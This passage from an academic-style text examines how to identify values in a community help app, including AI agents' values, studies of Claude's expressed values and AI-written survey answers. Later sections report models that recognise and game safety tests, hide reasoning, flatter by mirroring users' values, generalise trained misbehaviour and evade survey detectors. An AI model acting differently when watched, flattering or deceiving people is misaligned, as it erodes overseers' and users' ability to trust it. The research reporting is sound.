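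Ranking a person's values from choices alone requires knowing which values each policy serves. The software treats a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 of the reasons people wrote for that policy mentioned it. A value's score is the total points the person gave to the policies it is relevant to.

Suppose a resident gives 60 points to large-scale generation in a few places and 40 to leaving things to the market. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to both policies, so it scores 100. Landscape is relevant only to the first, so it scores 60. Her points therefore rank cost-effectiveness above landscape. But she writes only one reason, which is that large-scale generation keeps turbines out of most of the countryside. The software classes this as a conflict and resolves it in favour of her written reason, by assuming that cost-effectiveness played no part in her support for large-scale generation.

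| Value | Score from choices | Score after using her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 60 | 60 |
| Leadership | 40 | 40 |
| Cooperation | 40 | 40 |
| Self-determination | 0 | 0 |

As written, the algorithm removes too much because it doesn't check whether the higher-ranked value was also mentioned. If she had written "cheap, and it keeps turbines out of sight", the algorithm would still have removed cost-effectiveness.

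The full method also compares the reasons a person gives for different policies and uses reasons to break ties. To test it, two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. The evaluators judged 269 pairs of values in common and agreed on only 122 (45%). On those 122, the full method matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Using only the reasons worked almost as well as the full method.

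The figure of 2.64 is weaker evidence about choices than it seems, because the method for inferring values from choices was crude. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so it came first or joint first for every participant, whatever they chose. The two most popular policies received more than half the points on average, but they counted equally towards all five values, so points given to them could not affect anyone's ranking. The evaluators also saw only pairs on which the methods had disagreed.

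The next stage is meant to find the people worth questioning. A language model labels the values in everyone's reasons, and the software ranks each person's values twice, once from choices and once from reasons. It measures how far apart the two rankings are:

*d* = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |*x*ⱼₖ − *y*ⱼₖ|

Here *x*ⱼₖ is 1 if the person's choices put value *j* above value *k*, −1 if they put it below, and 0 for a tie, and *y*ⱼₖ is the same for the person's reasons. Each pair of values that the two rankings put in opposite order adds 2 to the distance, and each pair tied in only one ranking adds 1. Software agents would ask the people with the largest distances whether the model had interpreted their reasons correctly, and the model would learn from the answers.

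Liscio and colleagues simulated this stage by hiding the annotators' labels and revealing them as though the selected participants had replied, adding about 5% of the participants in each round. The model improved quickly, but no more than when the software picked people at random. All three selection methods came close to the model's best performance after using about 30% of the reasons.

One likely explanation is that the distance picks out people who wrote very little. If a participant's reasons mention none of the five values, all ten pairs are tied, and the distance from any choice ranking without ties is 10. If a participant's reasons rank last the value that their choices rank first, and the other values stay in the same order, the distance is only 8. Liscio and colleagues noticed that their method favoured people who had given few reasons. Counting only the pairs in opposite order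 would give the first participant 0 and the second 4, so the questions would go to people who had actually contradicted themselves.

Asking whether the model read a reason correctly can only reveal measurement errors. If Joost wrote "everyone deserves help", he would confirm that he meant equality, and the software would keep ranking equality above the values his choices suggested. The method gives sincere statements priority over choices, and evaluators who read the same reasons can't show whether that is right. Liscio and colleagues suggest that people with a confirmed conflict could reflect on it and then change their choices or add reasons, but they haven't tried this. Joost would see the list of people he has helped next to his words about equality, and say which he wants uHelp to follow.

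## Artificial members of the community

Suppose uHelp's developers add a language-model agent that suggests a volunteer for each request and messages members who haven't replied. It writes in its messages that everyone deserves help equally, but it keeps suggesting the same six people, who reply fastest. Faced with a similar mismatch, Joost could say whether he wants the app to follow his words or his actions. The agent would also answer that question, but it's less clear how much its answer should count, or whether its values belong on the community's list.

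### Holding values and expressing them

Some philosophers think that software agents can have desires in the ordinary sense. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) defends this view for language agents, whose memory consists of written sentences. One of its arguments relies on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of the mind, and runs roughly like this:

1. Anything has beliefs and desires if it has internal states that mean something, that cause its behaviour, and that work broadly as everyday psychology says beliefs and desires do.
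2. The sentences in a language agent's memory mean something and directly affect what it does.
3. Everyday psychology is largely true of such agents. For example, an agent with a stored goal and a known way to reach it will usually take that way.
4. So language agents have beliefs and desires.

One could object that beliefs and desires also involve being disposed to feel certain things. *AI Wellbeing* replies that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who includes such dispositions in his account of belief, gives no argument that his account explains more than one without them.

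But valuing something takes more than desiring it. On Watson's account, it means judging the thing worth having or doing. If the uHelp agent's memory contains "treat all members equally", a developer could replace the sentence with "favour members who donate", and the agent might well follow the new one just as readily. We would hesitate to say that a person whose priorities changed that easily had ever held them.

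Training makes some priorities harder to replace, though a company still chose them. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company tries to implement an ideal persona for its assistant, Claude. The company's role doesn't settle whether Claude holds values, because people also get many of theirs from parents and teachers. Whether an agent's priorities stay the same across situations seems more important, and researchers can test this.

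Designers can do most of their work without settling whether the agent holds values or only expresses them, because its suggestions affect who gets help either way. The question becomes pressing if someone proposes to give the agent's priorities their own weight.

### Whose values go on the list

Osman and d'Inverno define a collective as a group that contains both human and artificial individuals. Their value-aware agents understand their own values and form beliefs about those of others. They still hold that value identification should always establish what matters to the human stakeholders.

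These positions are compatible if the designer assesses the agent's behaviour against the community's values. The formula for alignment allows this, because it can score one party's behaviour against another's values. However, Osman and d'Inverno also suggest computing a collective's values from its members' taxonomies. If the members include artificial agents with their own taxonomies, the calculation needs an explicit rule to exclude them.

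Such a rule seems necessary, since anyone who runs an agent can copy it. Suppose 30 people give privacy an average weight of 0.8, and the developers add 10 copies of an agent whose weight for privacy is 0.2. The mean falls to (30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 40 = 0.65. With 90 copies, it falls to 0.35 without any person changing their mind, because the company that trained the agent has in effect voted 90 times.

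There is still a strong case for recording the agent's values separately. The agent helps decide whose requests get answered, so its priorities affect the members as much as a human coordinator's would. The developers can only notice a conflict between those priorities and the members' values if they have recorded both, and a merged list would hide it. The agent also writes messages, some of which may later be used as evidence of what the community cares about. Someone who knows what the agent typically expresses is more likely to recognise its contribution to that evidence.

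In Osman and d'Inverno's notation, one taxonomy can describe the human members' values, another the agent's, and a third what the members believe the agent's values to be. The third matters because members who are wrong about the agent's values may misinterpret its behaviour. For example, a member who thinks the agent puts equality first may conclude that nobody wanted to help her, when in fact the agent never suggested anyone who lives nearby.

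In a separate record of an agent's values, an entry that reads only "the agent values fairness" could mislead people, because it sounds like a finding about the agent's character. It would be better to note what each entry is based on, such as the agent's answers to questions or its actual suggestions, and to give the record no weight when combining the members' priorities. If philosophers later establish that agents have interests of their own, a community could reconsider that weight, but it would still need a rule for how to count copies of an agent.

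### Thousands of values in Claude's conversations

The largest attempt to record an AI system's values in real use comes from Anthropic. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. They infer values from responses and make no claim about what the model is like inside. Their method works in stages:

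1. They took a random sample of 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025.
2. A language model removed conversations in which Claude's answers relied mainly on facts, which left 308,210, or 44%.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and gave short names to the values on each side. If a user complained that a job didn't match its description and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".
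4. To protect privacy, the software discarded labels that came up in only one or a few conversations.
5. It turned the labels for Claude's values into vectors and grouped similar ones, and researchers edited the names of the groups.

This produced 3,307 distinct values for Claude and 2,483 for its users. Claude's values formed 266 clusters, then 26 broader ones, and finally five: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of the values Claude expressed. Huang and colleagues found an apparent equivalent for every value on Schwartz's list, but his list has no obvious place for some of Claude's values, such as "logical coherence".

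The hierarchy helps show how one general value takes different forms in different settings. Autonomy, for example, appears as "patient autonomy" in healthcare, "learner autonomy" in education and "team autonomy" at work.

It would be a mistake to conclude from the two totals that Claude has more values than its users.

| | Claude | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct values | 3,307 | 2,483 |
| What the software counted | Stated and implied values | Stated values only |
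| Average mentions per conversation | 4.0 | 1.48 |
| Conversations with no values | 1.4% | 54.9% |
| Most common value | Helpfulness (23.4%) | Authenticity (3.8%) |

Huang and colleagues counted only users' explicit values, again to protect privacy. Suppose a user is choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground for a family reunion, and says she wants everyone to come to bring the family closer. The software would record "family bonds" but not "economic inclusivity", even if she had mentioned the prices. If Claude recommended the campground so that everyone could afford it, the software could record "economic inclusivity" for Claude.

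Another result suggests how much this rule leaves out. Users explicitly stated a value in 45.1% of conversations, but when the software classified how Claude had responded to users' values, it found such values in 64.3%.

The totals also depend on the number of mentions. At the average rates, Claude's side had about 1.2 million mentions and the users' side about 460,000. Users therefore had twice as many distinct values per thousand mentions (5.4 against Claude's 2.7), but this comparison isn't fair either, because new labels become rarer as a sample grows. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to both sides and draw an equal number of mentions from each.

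The users' list only partly reflects what people care about in life. "Authenticity" came up most often when people were writing marketing content, fiction or job applications, so it was often a quality they wanted in a text. Claude did the labelling and, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, may have been predisposed to find helpfulness in its own answers. Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels they checked, but a label can be acceptable without being the best one.

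The study also shows why an agent can express a value without holding it. A few conversations had labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" on Claude's side. The researchers passed these to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A designer might well list "dominance" among the values an agent has expressed, but it would be odd to say the agent holds that value just because one user elicited it.

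A small community couldn't copy the method unchanged. If uHelp discarded every label found in only one or two members' conversations, it would lose the unusual values that are most important to identify.

### When a model may answer "it depends"

Developers can also ask a model which values it puts first, then see what it chooses in particular cases. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) did this with 23 general questions, each phrased in ten ways and paired with scenarios that varied one detail at a time, such as a name or a probability. It measured how much a model's chance of following a principle changed between the general questions and the scenarios. If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten general questions but follows it in half of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.4.

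The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reversed its choice completely.

Some of this deviation is probably noise. A model with no preference that picked at random in two sets of ten questions would show an average deviation of about 0.18. Some pairs also don't test the same principle in both questions. In one pair, the general question asks whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the scenario asks the model, in the role of a man called Peter, which of two women he likes. Another pair asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, then makes the model choose "she" or "he" for a nurse, so a model that answered yes to the first question could not pick a neutral word in the second.

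In *Mind the Gap* (January 2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested what happens when models don't have to choose. They asked 24 language models which value mattered more in pairs from a list of 16, drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI, and used the answers to build a stated ranking for each model. They built a second ranking from each model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. In some conditions, the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings.

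They compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is negative if one ranking tends to reverse the other.

| Comparing values | Resolving dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely, about 0.2 for LLaMA 3.1 405B |
| May decline | Must choose | Higher, about 0.7 for the same model |
| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models |

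The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is large. With 16 values and no ties, a correlation of 0.2 means that a value's positions in the two rankings typically differ by nearly six places, which is not much better than a random order. At 0.7, they typically differ by between three and four. The correlation probably rose because many forced answers were close to arbitrary, and removing them left the comparisons on which the model's priorities were fairly settled.

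At least some models do seem to have something stable to find, but it covers only part of the list. Even the most decisive model declined 48.2% of the abstract comparisons, and some models declined all of them.

Many models declined to choose in most of the dilemmas in the last condition, so the fall there is not evidence that models act against their values. A model that declined 95% of the dilemmas would leave 150 choices from which to rank 16 values, and a correlation based on so few choices is weak evidence of which values the model puts first.

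The claim "This model values truthfulness above privacy" is incomplete unless it is reported with the answers the model was allowed to give and how often it declined to choose, because the same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on the format. For the uHelp agent, a better entry would be that it put privacy before speed in 40 of 60 cases, speed before privacy in 5, and declined to choose in 15. "It depends" can also be the most sensible answer. A doctor who said this about autonomy and beneficence would still have values, but her answer could not be included in a ranking.

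The choices in these two studies also count only loosely as "revealed" preferences, because the models were answering questions about stories, much as people in surveys say what they would pay. The uHelp agent's record of whom it suggested is closer to actual behaviour.

Mahajan and colleagues tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This rarely helped, and it consistently widened the gap for Claude models. They cite earlier work in which a similar method improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. A developer who puts a community's long list of ranked values into an agent's instructions therefore shouldn't assume the agent will follow it.

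### Agents that recognise a test

People behave better when they know someone is watching, and evidence from late 2026 suggests that this is a growing problem with AI models too, which often suspect they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. A quick and tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that one Claude model cheated much less often when a line in its prompt mentioned a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

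A model's written reasoning may not reveal its values. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers increasingly worry about reasoning that models don't put into words. Designers therefore have less reason to treat justifications as evidence of values when they come from an AI agent than when they come from a person.

Character traits trained in one situation may also fail to carry over to another. An agent that learned patience by answering members' questions, for example, could still be curt when it chases a late reply. The effects of training can also spread further than anyone intended. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, describes how training a model on one bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. His leading explanation is that the training sometimes changes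 the model's idea of the character it is playing.

Suppose uHelp's developers train the agent to exaggerate how urgent requests are, because exaggeration gets more replies. The agent might then also mislead members about other things, and a profile made before the training would not show this. It makes sense to base the agent's record mainly on samples of its ordinary work, and to take new samples whenever the developers retrain it or its maker replaces the underlying model.

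Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes introspection adapters, an attempt to improve what models report about themselves. Researchers train a model to report behaviours it learned during earlier training, and the technique also worked on models that had learned their behaviours in very different ways. If such reports become reliable, asking an agent about its values will be more informative.

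### Models that answer surveys

Artificial members also make it harder to find out what the human members value. Someone who receives a questionnaire can have a language model fill it in, and the answers may look sensible.

Money is one reason to use AI to answer surveys. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Pew Research Center, 2026) describes people who take surveys only for the reward and make no effort to answer truthfully. It gives the example of someone with five AI accounts that each complete 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, which would earn the owner $30,000 a month. In Pew's own panel, each person has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month at an average of $11 per survey, so using AI would earn at most about $22 a month.

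A council should therefore worry more about a paid survey that anyone can join than about one sent to randomly chosen addresses. uHelp doesn't pay its members to answer questions, so their main motive would be to save effort.

Some AI-written survey answers are fairly easy to catch. Pew Research Center had reviewers mark open answers as "probable AI" if they contained phrases such as "As an AI" or were implausibly formal for a person. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) identified 49 suspicious answers from their repetitive structure, uniform phrasing and superficial personal details.

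*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) compared human and AI-assisted answers to three real surveys. Existing detectors easily spotted naive use of AI, but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent by keeping to one persona throughout. These agents still left traces in their behaviour. Combining several of these traces gave an average detection score 0.14 higher than the best existing detector's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

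Deleting every suspicious answer can do more harm than keeping them all. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers come from AI, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the human ones. It would flag 40 AI answers and 95 human ones, so about 70% of the deleted answers would come from real people. The people whose answers are deleted may differ from the rest, for instance because they write formally or in a second language. When Pew tested three screening methods, it found that matching respondents to voter records increased the error because it removed valid cases.

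Sometimes it's enough to ask respondents whether they are AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that AI agents that operate a web browser often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys not meant for them. It recommends explicit instructions, questions about AI use, open-ended questions that check attention, and software that records keystrokes. Recording keystrokes would be a poor choice for a survey about privacy, since the members who care most about privacy might refuse to take part.

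### Simulated respondents

Some researchers replace the people altogether. They give a language model a description of a person and ask it to answer as that person would. A simulation based on detailed data about one real individual is called a digital twin.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reviews evidence that discourages using twins to estimate each member's values instead of asking them. Across 19 preregistered studies, twins' answers correlated with those of the people they imitated at about 0.2 on average, which accounts for only 4% of the differences between people (0.2² = 0.04). The twins also varied less than the people did. More data about each person helped the twins reproduce how people differ from one another, but not their exact answers.

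Twins are better at reproducing average effects in experiments, which helps explain why they can look convincing. But an average is often of little use for understanding a community's values, because it can hide sharp disagreement.

Simulated differences between groups are also unreliable. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew report, concludes that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) finds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal. One would expect this pattern if the model answers as a typical member of each group. Suppose 60% of farmers and 50% of shopkeepers call landscape essential. A simulation might report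 95% and 20%, and the council would see a conflict between two groups that hold similar views.

Culture is another weakness of these models. *Answering the persona, not the person* also covers a comparison of models with 67,201 people from 74 countries. The models reproduced most of the differences linked to traits such as age and sex, but only about half of the cultural dimensions.

A fair test of simulated respondents compares them with a simple baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) does this with 16 questions from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Its baseline predicts each person's answer from how real people with the same demographic traits answered. Simulated respondents that predict answers no better than this baseline add nothing to a table of averages, however fluently they explain their answers.

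Simulations have one reasonable use in identifying values. Developers could ask simulated members what might worry them about a new feature, then put the suggestions to real members, who can reject the bad ones. But if no simulated member mentions shame, that is no evidence that real members don't feel it.

### Writing help that makes people sound alike

Many people who use AI to answer a question already have a view and only want help expressing it. For example, a uHelp member might write, "I'd die if the neighbours knew I can't manage my own shopping," and an assistant might turn this into "I value discretion and respect for personal boundaries." The new sentence is polite and not exactly false, but a reader would probably label it as privacy, when the original was about shame.

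Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, study how survey participants use language models to answer open-ended questions, and the resulting homogenisation, in which different people's answers become more alike. This affects the answers that designers collect to avoid the limits of a fixed list.

An AI assistant that helps members write their answers can add values as well as blur them. *Values in the Wild* found that Claude expressed transparency in 17.4% of the conversations studied. If a similar assistant adds a line about transparency to the answers of ten members in a community of forty, a quarter of the community will seem to value it, though perhaps none of the ten would have mentioned it on their own. A method that clusters values from text would then probably give transparency its own group.

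Methods that rely on agreement between people are especially vulnerable to answers copied from an AI assistant. Cultural consensus analysis assumes that informants answer independently. On yes-or-no questions, two informants who each know half the answers and guess the rest should agree 62.5% of the time. If both paste in the same assistant's answers, they agree every time, and the analysis rates them as perfectly competent. With enough such informants, the analysis would recover the assistant's answers instead of the community's shared culture.

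Banning writing help would create a different bias, because someone whose hands are too stiff to type, or who is unsure of the language, might not answer at all. Designers could let people record a spoken answer or submit rough notes, and ask those who used AI to keep their first draft. They could also read the finished answer back and ask whether anything important is missing, as the member in the shopping example might well say it is.

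### Groups of people and agents

An agent can influence the values people express even when it isn't writing for them. *Values in the Wild* reports that Claude supported users' values in about two-thirds of the conversations where users expressed values, and resisted them in about 8%. When Claude was supportive and the user displayed a value, Claude expressed the same value 20.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate or a form of flattery. They also didn't record who expressed a value first, so the figure can't show who influenced whom.

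On uHelp, mirroring could strengthen whatever each member already believes. A member who complains about people who only take might get a sympathetic message about reciprocity, while another gets one about generosity. Each could conclude that the app, and perhaps the community, shares their view. This would be a new source of the pluralistic ignorance that psychologists found among students.

Agents may also behave differently together than they do when tested one at a time. In research summarised on the *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. Those teams had no human members, so the result may not apply to a group in which people can object. Still, if uHelp used one agent to choose volunteers and another to write to them, its developers would need to examine how the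 two behave together as well as individually.

The developers could measure the agents' influence on members by introducing the agents in stages. They could give the agents to a randomly chosen half of uHelp's local groups first, and survey all members privately about their values beforehand and six months later. If members' priorities changed more in the groups with agents, the agents would be the likely cause. The developers should also ask members what they think other members value, since those beliefs could change first. With only a handful of local groups, though, one unusual group could produce the whole difference, so the developers would need to talk to its members before attributing the difference to the agents.
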